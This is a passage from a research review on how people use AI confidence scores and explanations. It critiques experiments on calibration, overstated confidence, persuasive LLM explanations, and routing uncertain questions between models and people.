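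Nizri and colleagues set γ to 0.71, an estimate from an earlier survey of Americans. With that value, people treat a probability of 0.9 as 0.79 and a probability of 0.1 as 0.17. The correction works backwards from this. To make people act as if the probability were 0.8, the system has to display a higher number. The formula has no simple inverse, so they use the approximation

$$w^{-1}(p) \approx \frac{p^{1/\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{1/\gamma} + (1-p)^{1/\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

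This turns 0.8 into 0.94 and 0.2 into 0.13. Nizri and colleagues report that the approximation has an average error of less than one percentage point, but it is less accurate for high probabilities. The exact inverse of 0.8 is about 0.91, so the displayed 0.94 is about 3 points too high.

The correction had no significant effect on trust ratings, but it did affect people's actions. In both experiments, actions correlated more strongly with probabilities that were calibrated and corrected than with those that were only calibrated. Correcting the uncalibrated probabilities helped clearly only in the rain experiment.

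Spreading the scores further apart can raise their correlation with people's ratings without improving people's decisions. Suppose someone's rating equals the displayed probability plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the probabilities also have a standard deviation of 0.25, the correlation is 0.71. Stretching the probabilities to a standard deviation of 0.32 raises the correlation to 0.79, but the person is no better at deciding which loans to approve.

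Nizri and colleagues included a control group who saw similarly stretched probabilities followed by random outcomes. That group's actions correlated less with the probabilities, so people didn't simply follow extreme numbers regardless of the outcomes. But this doesn't rule out an effect of stretching when the forecasts are informative. The loan experiment could have settled this, since each decision earned or lost money, but the comparison between methods covers only trust and correlation.

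### When overstated confidence helps

Prospect theory is one reason to display a more extreme number than the true probability. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, instead learned the adjustment from data on how people respond to advice. They used four sets of 32 two-choice questions, in which people had to identify the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a comment was sarcastic, or whether someone's income was above a certain level.

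Participants marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice as a marker on the same scale, and could then move their own marker. They knew the advice was about 80% accurate but didn't find out whether individual answers were right. The "AI" advice was the average response of an earlier group of people, and its ECE was 0.074.

Vodrahalli and colleagues first collected responses from 246 people, who changed their response in about half of all cases. They fitted one small neural network to predict whether a person would respond to advice and another to predict by how much. They then looked for the displayed confidence that would make the predicted final answers as good as possible. If A is the log-odds of the original advice, the log-odds of the displayed confidence is

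$$\alpha|A| + \beta,$$

where α and β are fitted numbers that are never negative. The recommended answer stays the same. With α = β = 1, for example, a confidence of 0.6 becomes 0.80 and one of 0.8 becomes 0.92. As long as α is above zero, AUROC doesn't change.

In the main experiment, 50 new people per task saw either the original or the overstated confidence. Overstated confidence improved final accuracy in nearly all of the tasks. Vodrahalli and colleagues then repeated two of the tasks with British participants, again 50 per task. The overstated scores raised their final accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The improvement was statistically significant when the American and British results were combined.

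The likely explanation is that people relied too little on advice that was better than their own judgment. The table gives the results from the original data, before any adjustment.

| Task | People alone | Advice | People after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 63.7% | 90.1% | 75.5% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 87.5% | 77.1% |
| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 78.1% | 76.1% |
| Incomes | 70.1% | 78.1% | 73.6% |

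In every task, people would have done better by following all of the advice, so anything that made them follow it more often was likely to help, especially where the advice had the largest advantage. If people's errors were independent of the advice's errors, the advice would be right in 84% of disagreements about paintings and 60% of disagreements about incomes. Following the advice in ten more disagreements would then produce a net gain of about seven right answers for paintings but only two for incomes. Vodrahalli and colleagues did find larger gains for paintings and cities than for the other two tasks.

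Overstated confidence could have the opposite effect when the AI is less accurate than the person, as it did with scorer C. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only advice that was generally better than the participants' own answers and didn't test experts. They also say their method can mislead users and isn't suitable for practical use.

### Learning a model's scale from feedback

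Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants had no way to discover that the confidence was overstated, but participants in Li and Steyvers' *Learning to Trust* did. Li and Steyvers told 200 participants that an AI was judging which colour of dot was most common in an animation. The colours were actually equally common, so the AI's confidence was the only useful information participants had. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out whether their judgment was correct.

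The AI was right half the time. In three of the four groups, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones equally well, with an AUROC of about 0.998, but the confidence scale differed between these groups. In the fourth group, wrong answers had higher confidence than right ones.

| Confidence scores | Best threshold | Judged correctly, trials 1–10 | Judged correctly, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
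| Standard | 0.50 | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 0.75 | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 0.25 | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 0.50 | 42% | 69% |

Overconfident scores harmed people's judgments at first. In the first ten trials, people who saw these scores accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 48% in the standard group. By the last ten trials, they accepted 19%, and the groups with shifted scales did as well as the standard group.

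Reversed scores were much harder to learn. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of the people shown reversed scores judged no more than 60% of the answers correctly, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. That 44% had mostly stopped using the scores but had not learned to reverse them.

To describe the learning, Li and Steyvers fitted a model in which a person turns the AI's confidence c into a belief v that the AI is right:

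$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. After each trial, both values change in proportion to the difference between the person's belief and the outcome. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w averaged 0.69. Someone with those values would treat a confidence of 10% as 29%, 50% as 65% and 90% as 89%. They would overrate low scores, as prospect theory predicts, but hardly underrate high ones. A single correction based on a survey about other decisions may therefore not suit every task.

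These results suggest that people can compensate for poor calibration when the scores rank answers well and feedback is quick. But an AUROC of 0.998 makes the link between scores and correctness unusually easy to see. With an AUROC of 0.75, many wrong answers would score higher than correct ones, so people would need more trials to learn how to interpret the scores.

### Scores that fit a person's own judgment

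Even perfectly calibrated scores may not help a person much if they are poorly aligned with the person's own estimates, meaning that an outcome is sometimes less likely when both the score and the person's estimate are higher. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) used a card game to test the effect of alignment. They recruited 703 people, 302 of whom only supplied data for adjusting the AI.

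In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards. The player guessed the colour of a card drawn at random from the pile and said how confident they were that it was red. The player then saw the AI's estimate of the chance of red and could change the guess. Each right guess won a point and each wrong one lost a point, and players received a bonus of £0.12 per point at the end.

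The AI's estimates were calibrated by design. For example, it might state a 46% chance of red for each of two 65-card piles, one with 36 red cards and one with 24, because the piles average 30 red cards.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez varied alignment by changing which cards the player saw. The low-alignment group saw a biased sample that made the redder pile look blacker and the blacker pile look redder. A player with the 36-card pile would probably see mostly black cards, and the AI's 46% also leans towards black, though red is more likely. A second group saw a sample biased the other way, which made the redder pile look even redder, and a third saw a fair sample. All three groups had the same AI and about 100 players each.

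The outcome was how often players' final guess matched the more common colour in the pile, so the luck of the draw did not affect it. Players whose first guess was wrong by this standard corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often in the two groups with better alignment than in the low-alignment group. The low-alignment group did worst even though it had the lowest ECE of the three, at 0.036 compared with 0.055 and 0.090.

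This clearly shows that good calibration doesn't guarantee useful advice, but the reason for the difference between the groups is less clear. The groups saw different cards, so they made their first mistakes in different situations. The AI also disagreed less often with players in the low-alignment group, which gave them fewer reasons to reconsider. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculate that the best possible result from always trusting higher numbers more was almost the same in every group, so players in the low-alignment group did much worse than even that rule allowed.

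A fourth group saw the same misleading cards as the low-alignment group, but with AI estimates adjusted to the player's own confidence. The adjustment used multicalibration, with players' confidence divided into four levels. It reduced the largest alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12 and raised the matching rate by about 2 points, both when the first guess was right and when it was wrong, though the evidence for an improvement was strong only when the guess was right. This benefit is small for a method that needed data from hundreds of extra players, but Corvelo Benz and colleagues suggest that more data or finer adjustments might increase it. The method also relies on people reporting their confidence consistently, and they note that noisy reports can affect alignment.

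Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) reanalysed data from Vodrahalli and colleagues' four tasks. Participants appeared to treat a higher number from the AI as a higher chance of the outcome, regardless of their own initial confidence. Alignment failed in three of the tasks (paintings, sarcasm and incomes), so trusting higher numbers more couldn't have been the best policy in those tasks.

### When relying on the right cases doesn't raise accuracy

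Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that showing people a confidence score led them to rely on the AI more when it was confident, but did not find that this made their decisions more accurate.

The experiment on confidence had 72 participants, who predicted whether people in census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants earned 5 cents for each correct prediction and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. They saw eight facts about each person, such as age and occupation, and how many out of ten people with each characteristic earned more than $50,000. These figures and some training were meant to make participants about as accurate as the AI.

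Some participants saw a message saying how many times out of ten the AI was correct on similar people. The experiment also varied whether participants saw the prediction or had to decide whether to delegate to the AI without seeing it, and whether the AI lacked one of the eight facts. Each of the eight combinations had only nine participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on accuracy.

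Participants and the AI were also working from nearly the same facts, which is a good reason to expect little effect. They probably found the same cases hard, so participants would gain little by rejecting the AI's advice in those cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people need to bring knowledge that makes up for the AI's errors. Making up for those errors was easier in the dot experiment, where they were simulated and people could still do fairly well when the AI's confidence was low.

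In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. The effect of the AI's explanation depended substantially on the explanation's quality.

### Accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice

Final accuracy doesn't show whether an error came from accepting wrong advice or from rejecting correct advice. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, AAAI 2026) measured the two separately. For each of 20 logic puzzles with five options, the 184 participants gave an answer, saw advice from a simulated AI, and could then change their answer. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles. It expressed its confidence in words, as high, medium or low, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how people read numbers.

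Fregosi and colleagues call advice "calibrated" when it is right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and "miscalibrated" when it is the reverse. But an AI that is calibrated in the usual sense would sometimes be wrong with high confidence. Their experiment is better understood as comparing advice that is more confident when it is right with advice that is more confident when it is wrong, which is closer to a test of discrimination.

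Advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 points, with a margin of error of 2 or 3 points, when confidence was high for correct advice and low for incorrect advice. When this pattern was reversed, the gain was only 2 points and might have been zero.

Fregosi and colleagues found that people both followed wrong advice and rejected right advice, and that the advice's confidence affected how often they did each. When people were initially right and received wrong advice, they switched 0.14 times as often as they kept their answer if the advice had low confidence, and 0.46 times as often if it had high confidence. When people were initially wrong and received right advice, they rejected it about half as often as they accepted it if it had high confidence, but about six times as often if it had low confidence. A study of overreliance alone would have missed how much low confidence led people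 to reject right advice.

Participants also rated advice as slightly more useful when its confidence was high for correct answers and low for incorrect ones, at 2.21 compared with 2.09 on a four-point scale. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may sense when confidence doesn't match correctness. But people can sometimes recognize the solution to a logic puzzle once they see it, so participants may have been responding to the answers themselves. Ratings differed much more between high-confidence and low-confidence advice, at 2.48 compared with 1.87.

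The design leaves some doubt about the size of these effects. Each puzzle always had the same advice with the same confidence, and everyone solved the puzzles in the same order. If the puzzles with misleading confidence happened to be harder, part of the 18-point difference would be due to their difficulty.

### Why the outcome measure matters

These studies disagree partly because they measured different things. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* finds that research on AI advice uses a wide range of outcome measures, including trust ratings, accuracy, agreement with the AI, switching to its answer, and separate measures of over- and under-reliance. Most of these can improve even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong.

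| Measure | What it counts | Another way it can rise |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | How much people say they trust the AI | The AI seems more certain |
| Agreement | Final answers that match the AI's | People accept more advice of every kind |
| Correlation | How closely actions follow the scores | The scores become more extreme |
| F1 | Right answers accepted, with a penalty for both kinds of error | People accept everything when most answers are right |
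| Final accuracy | Right answers after seeing advice | People rely more on an AI that is better than they are |
| Rejection of wrong advice | Wrong answers that people turn down | People reject everything |

Nizri and colleagues' results are consistent if trust ratings and correlation measure different things, since people can follow a forecast more closely without saying that they trust it more. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that overconfidence improved final accuracy, while Fregosi and colleagues found that confident wrong advice was harmful. Both can be true because people who rely more on good advice can gain more correct answers than they lose by following confident errors.

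People's confidence in their own decisions is also a poor measure of accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw an AI's answer, and was 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Their confidence increased even though the explanation hadn't made them more accurate. They had been told that the AI was about 76% accurate, so most of them probably followed it too little.

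F1 is especially hard to compare between studies because it depends on the model's base accuracy. Accepting every answer gives an F1 of 0.52 when 35% of the answers are right and 0.95 when 90% are. F1 also doesn't count correct rejections, so rejecting a wrong answer only avoids the penalty for accepting it.

Which scores are worth using depends on how much harm errors do, so counting the accepted answers isn't enough to decide. The next table uses Si and colleagues' 100 answers again. A person gets 1 point for each right answer they accept, loses a fixed amount for each wrong one they accept, and gets nothing for answers they reject.

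| Group or policy | Wrong answer costs 1/3 | Wrong answer costs 1 | Wrong answer costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confidence | 9 | −15 | −89 |
| Raw confidence | 11 | −15 | −91 |
| Temperature scaling | 15 | −7 | −71 |
| ConsCal | 16 | 0 | −48 |
| Always follow ConsCal | 20 | 3 | −48 |
| Accept every answer | 13 | −30 | −160 |
| Reject every answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ConsCal group did best of the four groups at every penalty for wrong answers. When the penalty was small, its members also did better than they would have by accepting or rejecting everything. When the penalty equaled the gain from a right answer, they did no better than someone who ignored the system. At a penalty of 3, an answer should be accepted only if it is at least 75% likely to be right. Only 53% of the answers that ConsCal scored 1 were right, so someone using its scores should have rejected them all.

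## Experiments with people who use language models

People who use a chatbot usually see an answer with an explanation but rarely a confidence score, so they have to judge from the text whether to believe the answer. Experiments that give participants numerical scores can't show how well people do this, because the participants already know how confident the model is.

### Confidence that readers infer from wording

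*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared models' internal confidence with the confidence that readers inferred from the models' explanations. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. For multiple choice, internal confidence was the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. For trivia, it was the probability the model assigned to "true" when asked whether its answer was true or false.

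Each model then explained its answers. In the first experiment, 122 people each read explanations for 40 questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be right, without seeing the model's internal confidence. The last column for each measure comes from a later simulation, in which the wording of the explanation matched the model's internal confidence.

| Model | ECE, model | ECE, readers | ECE, matched wording | AUROC, model | AUROC, readers | AUROC, matched wording |
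|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

The models' own AUROCs fall within the range that Yona and colleagues found for factual questions. The readers did only a little better than chance, and on the multiple-choice questions they were also much too confident in the answers.

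The gap in AUROC may be somewhat smaller than it looks. The formula in the paper counts only pairs where the right answer has strictly higher confidence than the wrong one, so ties count as losses. If the researchers' code does the same, the readers' AUROC is too low, because people often give several answers the same round number. The questions were also harder than usual, because the researchers chose them to cover the whole range of internal confidence. GPT-4o got 63% of them right, compared with 85% of the 5,000 trivia questions they came from.

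A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the wording and length of the explanations. Each explanation began with a statement that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of its answer, followed by long reasoning, short reasoning or none. For GPT-3.5, the median lengths of these explanations were 115, 34 and 9 words. People's confidence rose with both the certainty of the wording and the length of the explanation. The extra text didn't help them separate right answers from wrong ones, as their AUROC was 0.54 with long reasoning and 0.57 with none. Both values are low partly because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to the model's internal confidence.

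Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why default explanations sound too certain. People who rate answers during a model's training may prefer long, detailed ones. A model may also tend to produce text that supports an answer it has already given. The researchers test neither idea, but the second fits Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that models are more confident in an answer when it appears to be their own.

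### Wording that follows the model's confidence

To simulate matched wording, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases from the second experiment in which the wording already fit the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, they matched "not sure" to confidence up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" to 0.65–0.75, and "sure" to anything above 0.75. Compared with the default explanations, matched wording closed a third to two thirds of the AUROC gap between readers and model. It also lowered the readers' ECE for all three models.

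This is good evidence that wording can convey some of a model's internal confidence, but the size of the improvement is less certain. For each model, the researchers picked the thresholds that gave the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, the average AUROC over all the thresholds they tried was 0.649, so a little over half of the improvement remained. No participant used a system whose wording always matched its confidence.

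Instructing a model to sound unsure can change the content of its answer as well as the tone. In one question, a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered that the two carts have the same velocity after the collision. When the prompt asked for a short explanation of why it was not sure, the model falsely wrote that the velocities might differ, and then named another option as correct. A reader who doubted this answer might have been reacting to the bad physics rather than to the words "not sure". Adding a phrase about confidence to an unchanged explanation would avoid this problem.

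On the multiple-choice questions, people also chose an answer after reading the model's. They were right 51% of the time with GPT-3.5, compared with 52% for the model itself, and 45% of the time with PaLM2, compared with 47% for the model. They kept the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they changed it, their answer was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time.

Matched wording helped people recognize doubtful answers, but it didn't improve these choices because people had no better answer to use instead.

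### Explanations that persuade

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested which explanations help people detect wrong answers to problems they can't easily solve. The researchers gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek-R1 generated the answers, and the researchers chose the problems so that four of the eight answers each person saw were right. Participants earned $0.25 for each answer they judged correctly.

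The experiment had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the model's answer. Each of the others also saw one of the following: the model's full reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision | F1 | Judged correctly |
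|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.3% | 0.57 | 53.8% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 55.4% | 0.60 | 56.2% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 56.2% | 0.64 | 58.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 57.9% | 0.66 | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 59.1% | 0.63 | 60.4% |

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, showing people the full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers by about 15 points compared with showing the answer alone, and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. People who saw the full reasoning judged as many answers correctly as those who saw two-sided arguments. Only the one-sided argument raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the other explanations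 made people accept answers whether or not they were right.

People who saw the two-sided arguments accepted the fewest wrong answers, but they also accepted fewer right answers than people who saw the full reasoning. The two-sided arguments and the full reasoning are about equally useful if accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as accepting a right one does good, and the two-sided arguments are better if wrong answers do more harm.

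"False trust" in the paper's title means the share of accepted answers that were wrong. This share was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw no explanation, and lowest, at 40.9%, for those who saw both sides.

None of these differences is very certain. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 points, even before accounting for each person making several judgments. The fall in accepted errors from 54.2% to 46.9% could easily be due to chance.

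People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to their value. In 83% of cases, people said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although another model had written the argument afterwards. They said the same of the full reasoning in only 56.5% of cases. When people found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly, compared with 36% and 67% when they didn't. Most of the answers that came with reasoning people found unhelpful were wrong, so that reasoning may have been a useful warning.

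*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more persuasive explanations do more harm. GPT-4o predicted whether people in census data had incomes above a certain level and whether students would pass a course, and it was right about 70% of the time. The 320 participants saw the prediction either alone or with a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. After each decision, they found out whether they had been right.

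Explanations made people follow the predictions more often, though the increase over showing the prediction alone was significant only for neutral explanations. Extremely persuasive explanations didn't increase reliance further, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. People's accuracy didn't change significantly. In an exploratory analysis, much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions, which would explain why following a fairly accurate model more often didn't help.

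The unchanged accuracy is weak evidence by itself. If people had followed both right and wrong predictions 5 points more often, their accuracy would have risen by only 5 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 2 points. The experiment could easily have missed an improvement that small.

### Sources and visible contradictions

Readers can also look for signs that an answer is unreliable. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of them people's final answer was the same wrong one. Their average confidence in those nine was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than when they agreed with a right answer.

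Asking ChatGPT more questions rarely helped. The researchers suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong, but people kept their answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. One reason they gave for higher confidence was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer, but repetition is poor evidence when a model makes the same mistake every time.

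In the main experiment, 308 participants each answered eight yes-or-no or two-choice questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time. Theta's responses included an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither.

| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Own answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
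| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without help, people agreed with wrong answers more often than with right ones, because Kim and colleagues used only questions that fewer than half of an earlier group had answered correctly. The wrong answers to these questions tended to sound more plausible.

Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who were offered links and ignored them. More careful people may simply have been more likely to open links, so this difference doesn't measure the effect of checking. The sources were also mostly accurate and relevant,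 which users of other systems can't assume.

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with a contradictory explanation and 83.3% of those with a consistent one. Kim and colleagues cite a smaller fact-checking study by Si and others, with 16 people in each condition, which also found that inconsistencies can reduce overreliance.

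A visible contradiction in the explanation seems to help people reject wrong answers, but most people still accepted the wrong answer. The size of the effect is uncertain because contradictions arose naturally in only three questions, which may have differed from the others in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show how often a contradiction would lead people to reject a right answer.

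### Sending uncertain questions to people

A system can also use confidence to decide which questions to send to a person. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tests this with GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people recruited online. The questions covered general knowledge, long documents, factual searches and detecting deception. The researchers removed one set that was too easy for the model, which left 1,586 questions. They used 40% of these to calibrate confidence and choose thresholds, and tested the system on the other 952.

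The model answered each question 20 times and gave a confidence score each time. Its final answer was its most common one, and its confidence was the average of the scores it gave with that answer. Three to five people answered each question independently, and their majority answer counted as the human answer. The researchers corrected the human and model confidence scores with isotonic regression. One routing rule used the human answer only when human confidence was above one threshold and the model's confidence was below another.

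This combination was right 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini alone and 49.9% for people alone. The gain over GPT-5-mini alone is about four questions out of 952. If the true gain were 0.4 points, a study of this kind would produce a statistically significant result only 5.4% of the time, barely more often than if there were no gain. The result therefore doesn't show whether there was a small benefit or none, but it suggests that simple routing by confidence would not have helped these people and this model much.

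Part of the reason is that people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect routing rule would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The system achieved little of that possible improvement because the model's confidence was a poor guide to which questions those were.

Confidence was least useful on the three sets of questions about deception, where its AUROC was about 0.50, no better than chance. On one of these sets, the model was right 81.7% of the time and people were right 73.3% of the time, so sending a random tenth of the questions to people would lower accuracy by about 0.8 points on average.

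Yet in two of the deception sets, people and the model tended to make different mistakes, so better routing could have helped. People were good at noticing social manipulation and familiar signs of fraud, while the model was better at finding technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. A rule based on the kind of threat might work better than one based on confidence, but the study doesn't test this.

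### Showing two rival answers

The researchers then tried to help people with the questions on which the model was least confident. They chose 191 of these and used 122 for testing. In one condition, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before answering. This raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. GPT-5-mini alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question out of 122.

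People improved by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly. Their 5.3-point improvement on questions it had answered incorrectly was not statistically significant. About two thirds of the overall gain therefore came from questions that people could get right by adopting the model's answer. People tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

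The researchers interpret this as overreliance. That seems plausible, but people's accuracy didn't fall on the questions the model got wrong, so the suggestions did no overall harm there. A significant gain on one group of questions and a non-significant gain on the other also don't establish that the two gains differ. The experiment does show that a second answer was not enough to make people good at catching the model's errors.

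In another condition, the model split each question into smaller ones and sent people the ones where its confidence was below 0.8. It then combined all the answers. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long documents but lowered it by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. There were only 122 test questions across eight sets, so each of these figures depends on a few answers.

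Splitting up the questions didn't help at all with detecting deception. The model divided conversations by topic, for example into questions about gardening advice. None of the questions was about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, so there was no such question to send to a person when the model's confidence was low.

The paper also reports that this method didn't lead to the same overreliance, because people worked without seeing the model's answers. But it describes the method as showing people the model's proposed answers. This contradiction makes the comparison hard to interpret.

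### Lay participants and known answers

Nearly all participants in these experiments were members of the public, and most had little knowledge of the subject. This makes it easier to measure the effect of wording or explanations, because people can't rely on what they already know. But a doctor or an engineer who doubts an answer can often supply a better one, which Steyvers and colleagues' participants could not.

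In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw only the answer judged 80% of answers correctly when they said they knew the solution to the problem, and 47% when they said they couldn't solve it. With the various explanations, people judged between 51% and 59% correctly on problems they said they couldn't solve. These groups were small, and people can misjudge their own knowledge. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic were not clearly better at recognizing GPT-3.5's errors.

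The researchers also needed questions with known answers to score people's judgments. But many requests to a chatbot, such as for a business plan or a summary, have no single right answer, and a response can be partly right. Several experiments stopped people from searching for the answer themselves, but in everyday use the main benefit of a warning may be that it prompts someone to check.

Most experiments used a single model, and all the models are now old. Steyvers and colleagues found similar gaps with three models, which makes it less likely that their result depends on one model's style. Marusich and colleagues generated explanations with newer models and expect similar results because the text was similar, but they didn't test those explanations on people.

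The share of right answers can also change which kind of explanation looks best. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, half of the answers were right, and people did equally well with the full reasoning and with the two-sided arguments. If 90% of the answers had been right and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates, they would have judged 72% of the answers correctly with the full reasoning and 66% with the two-sided arguments.
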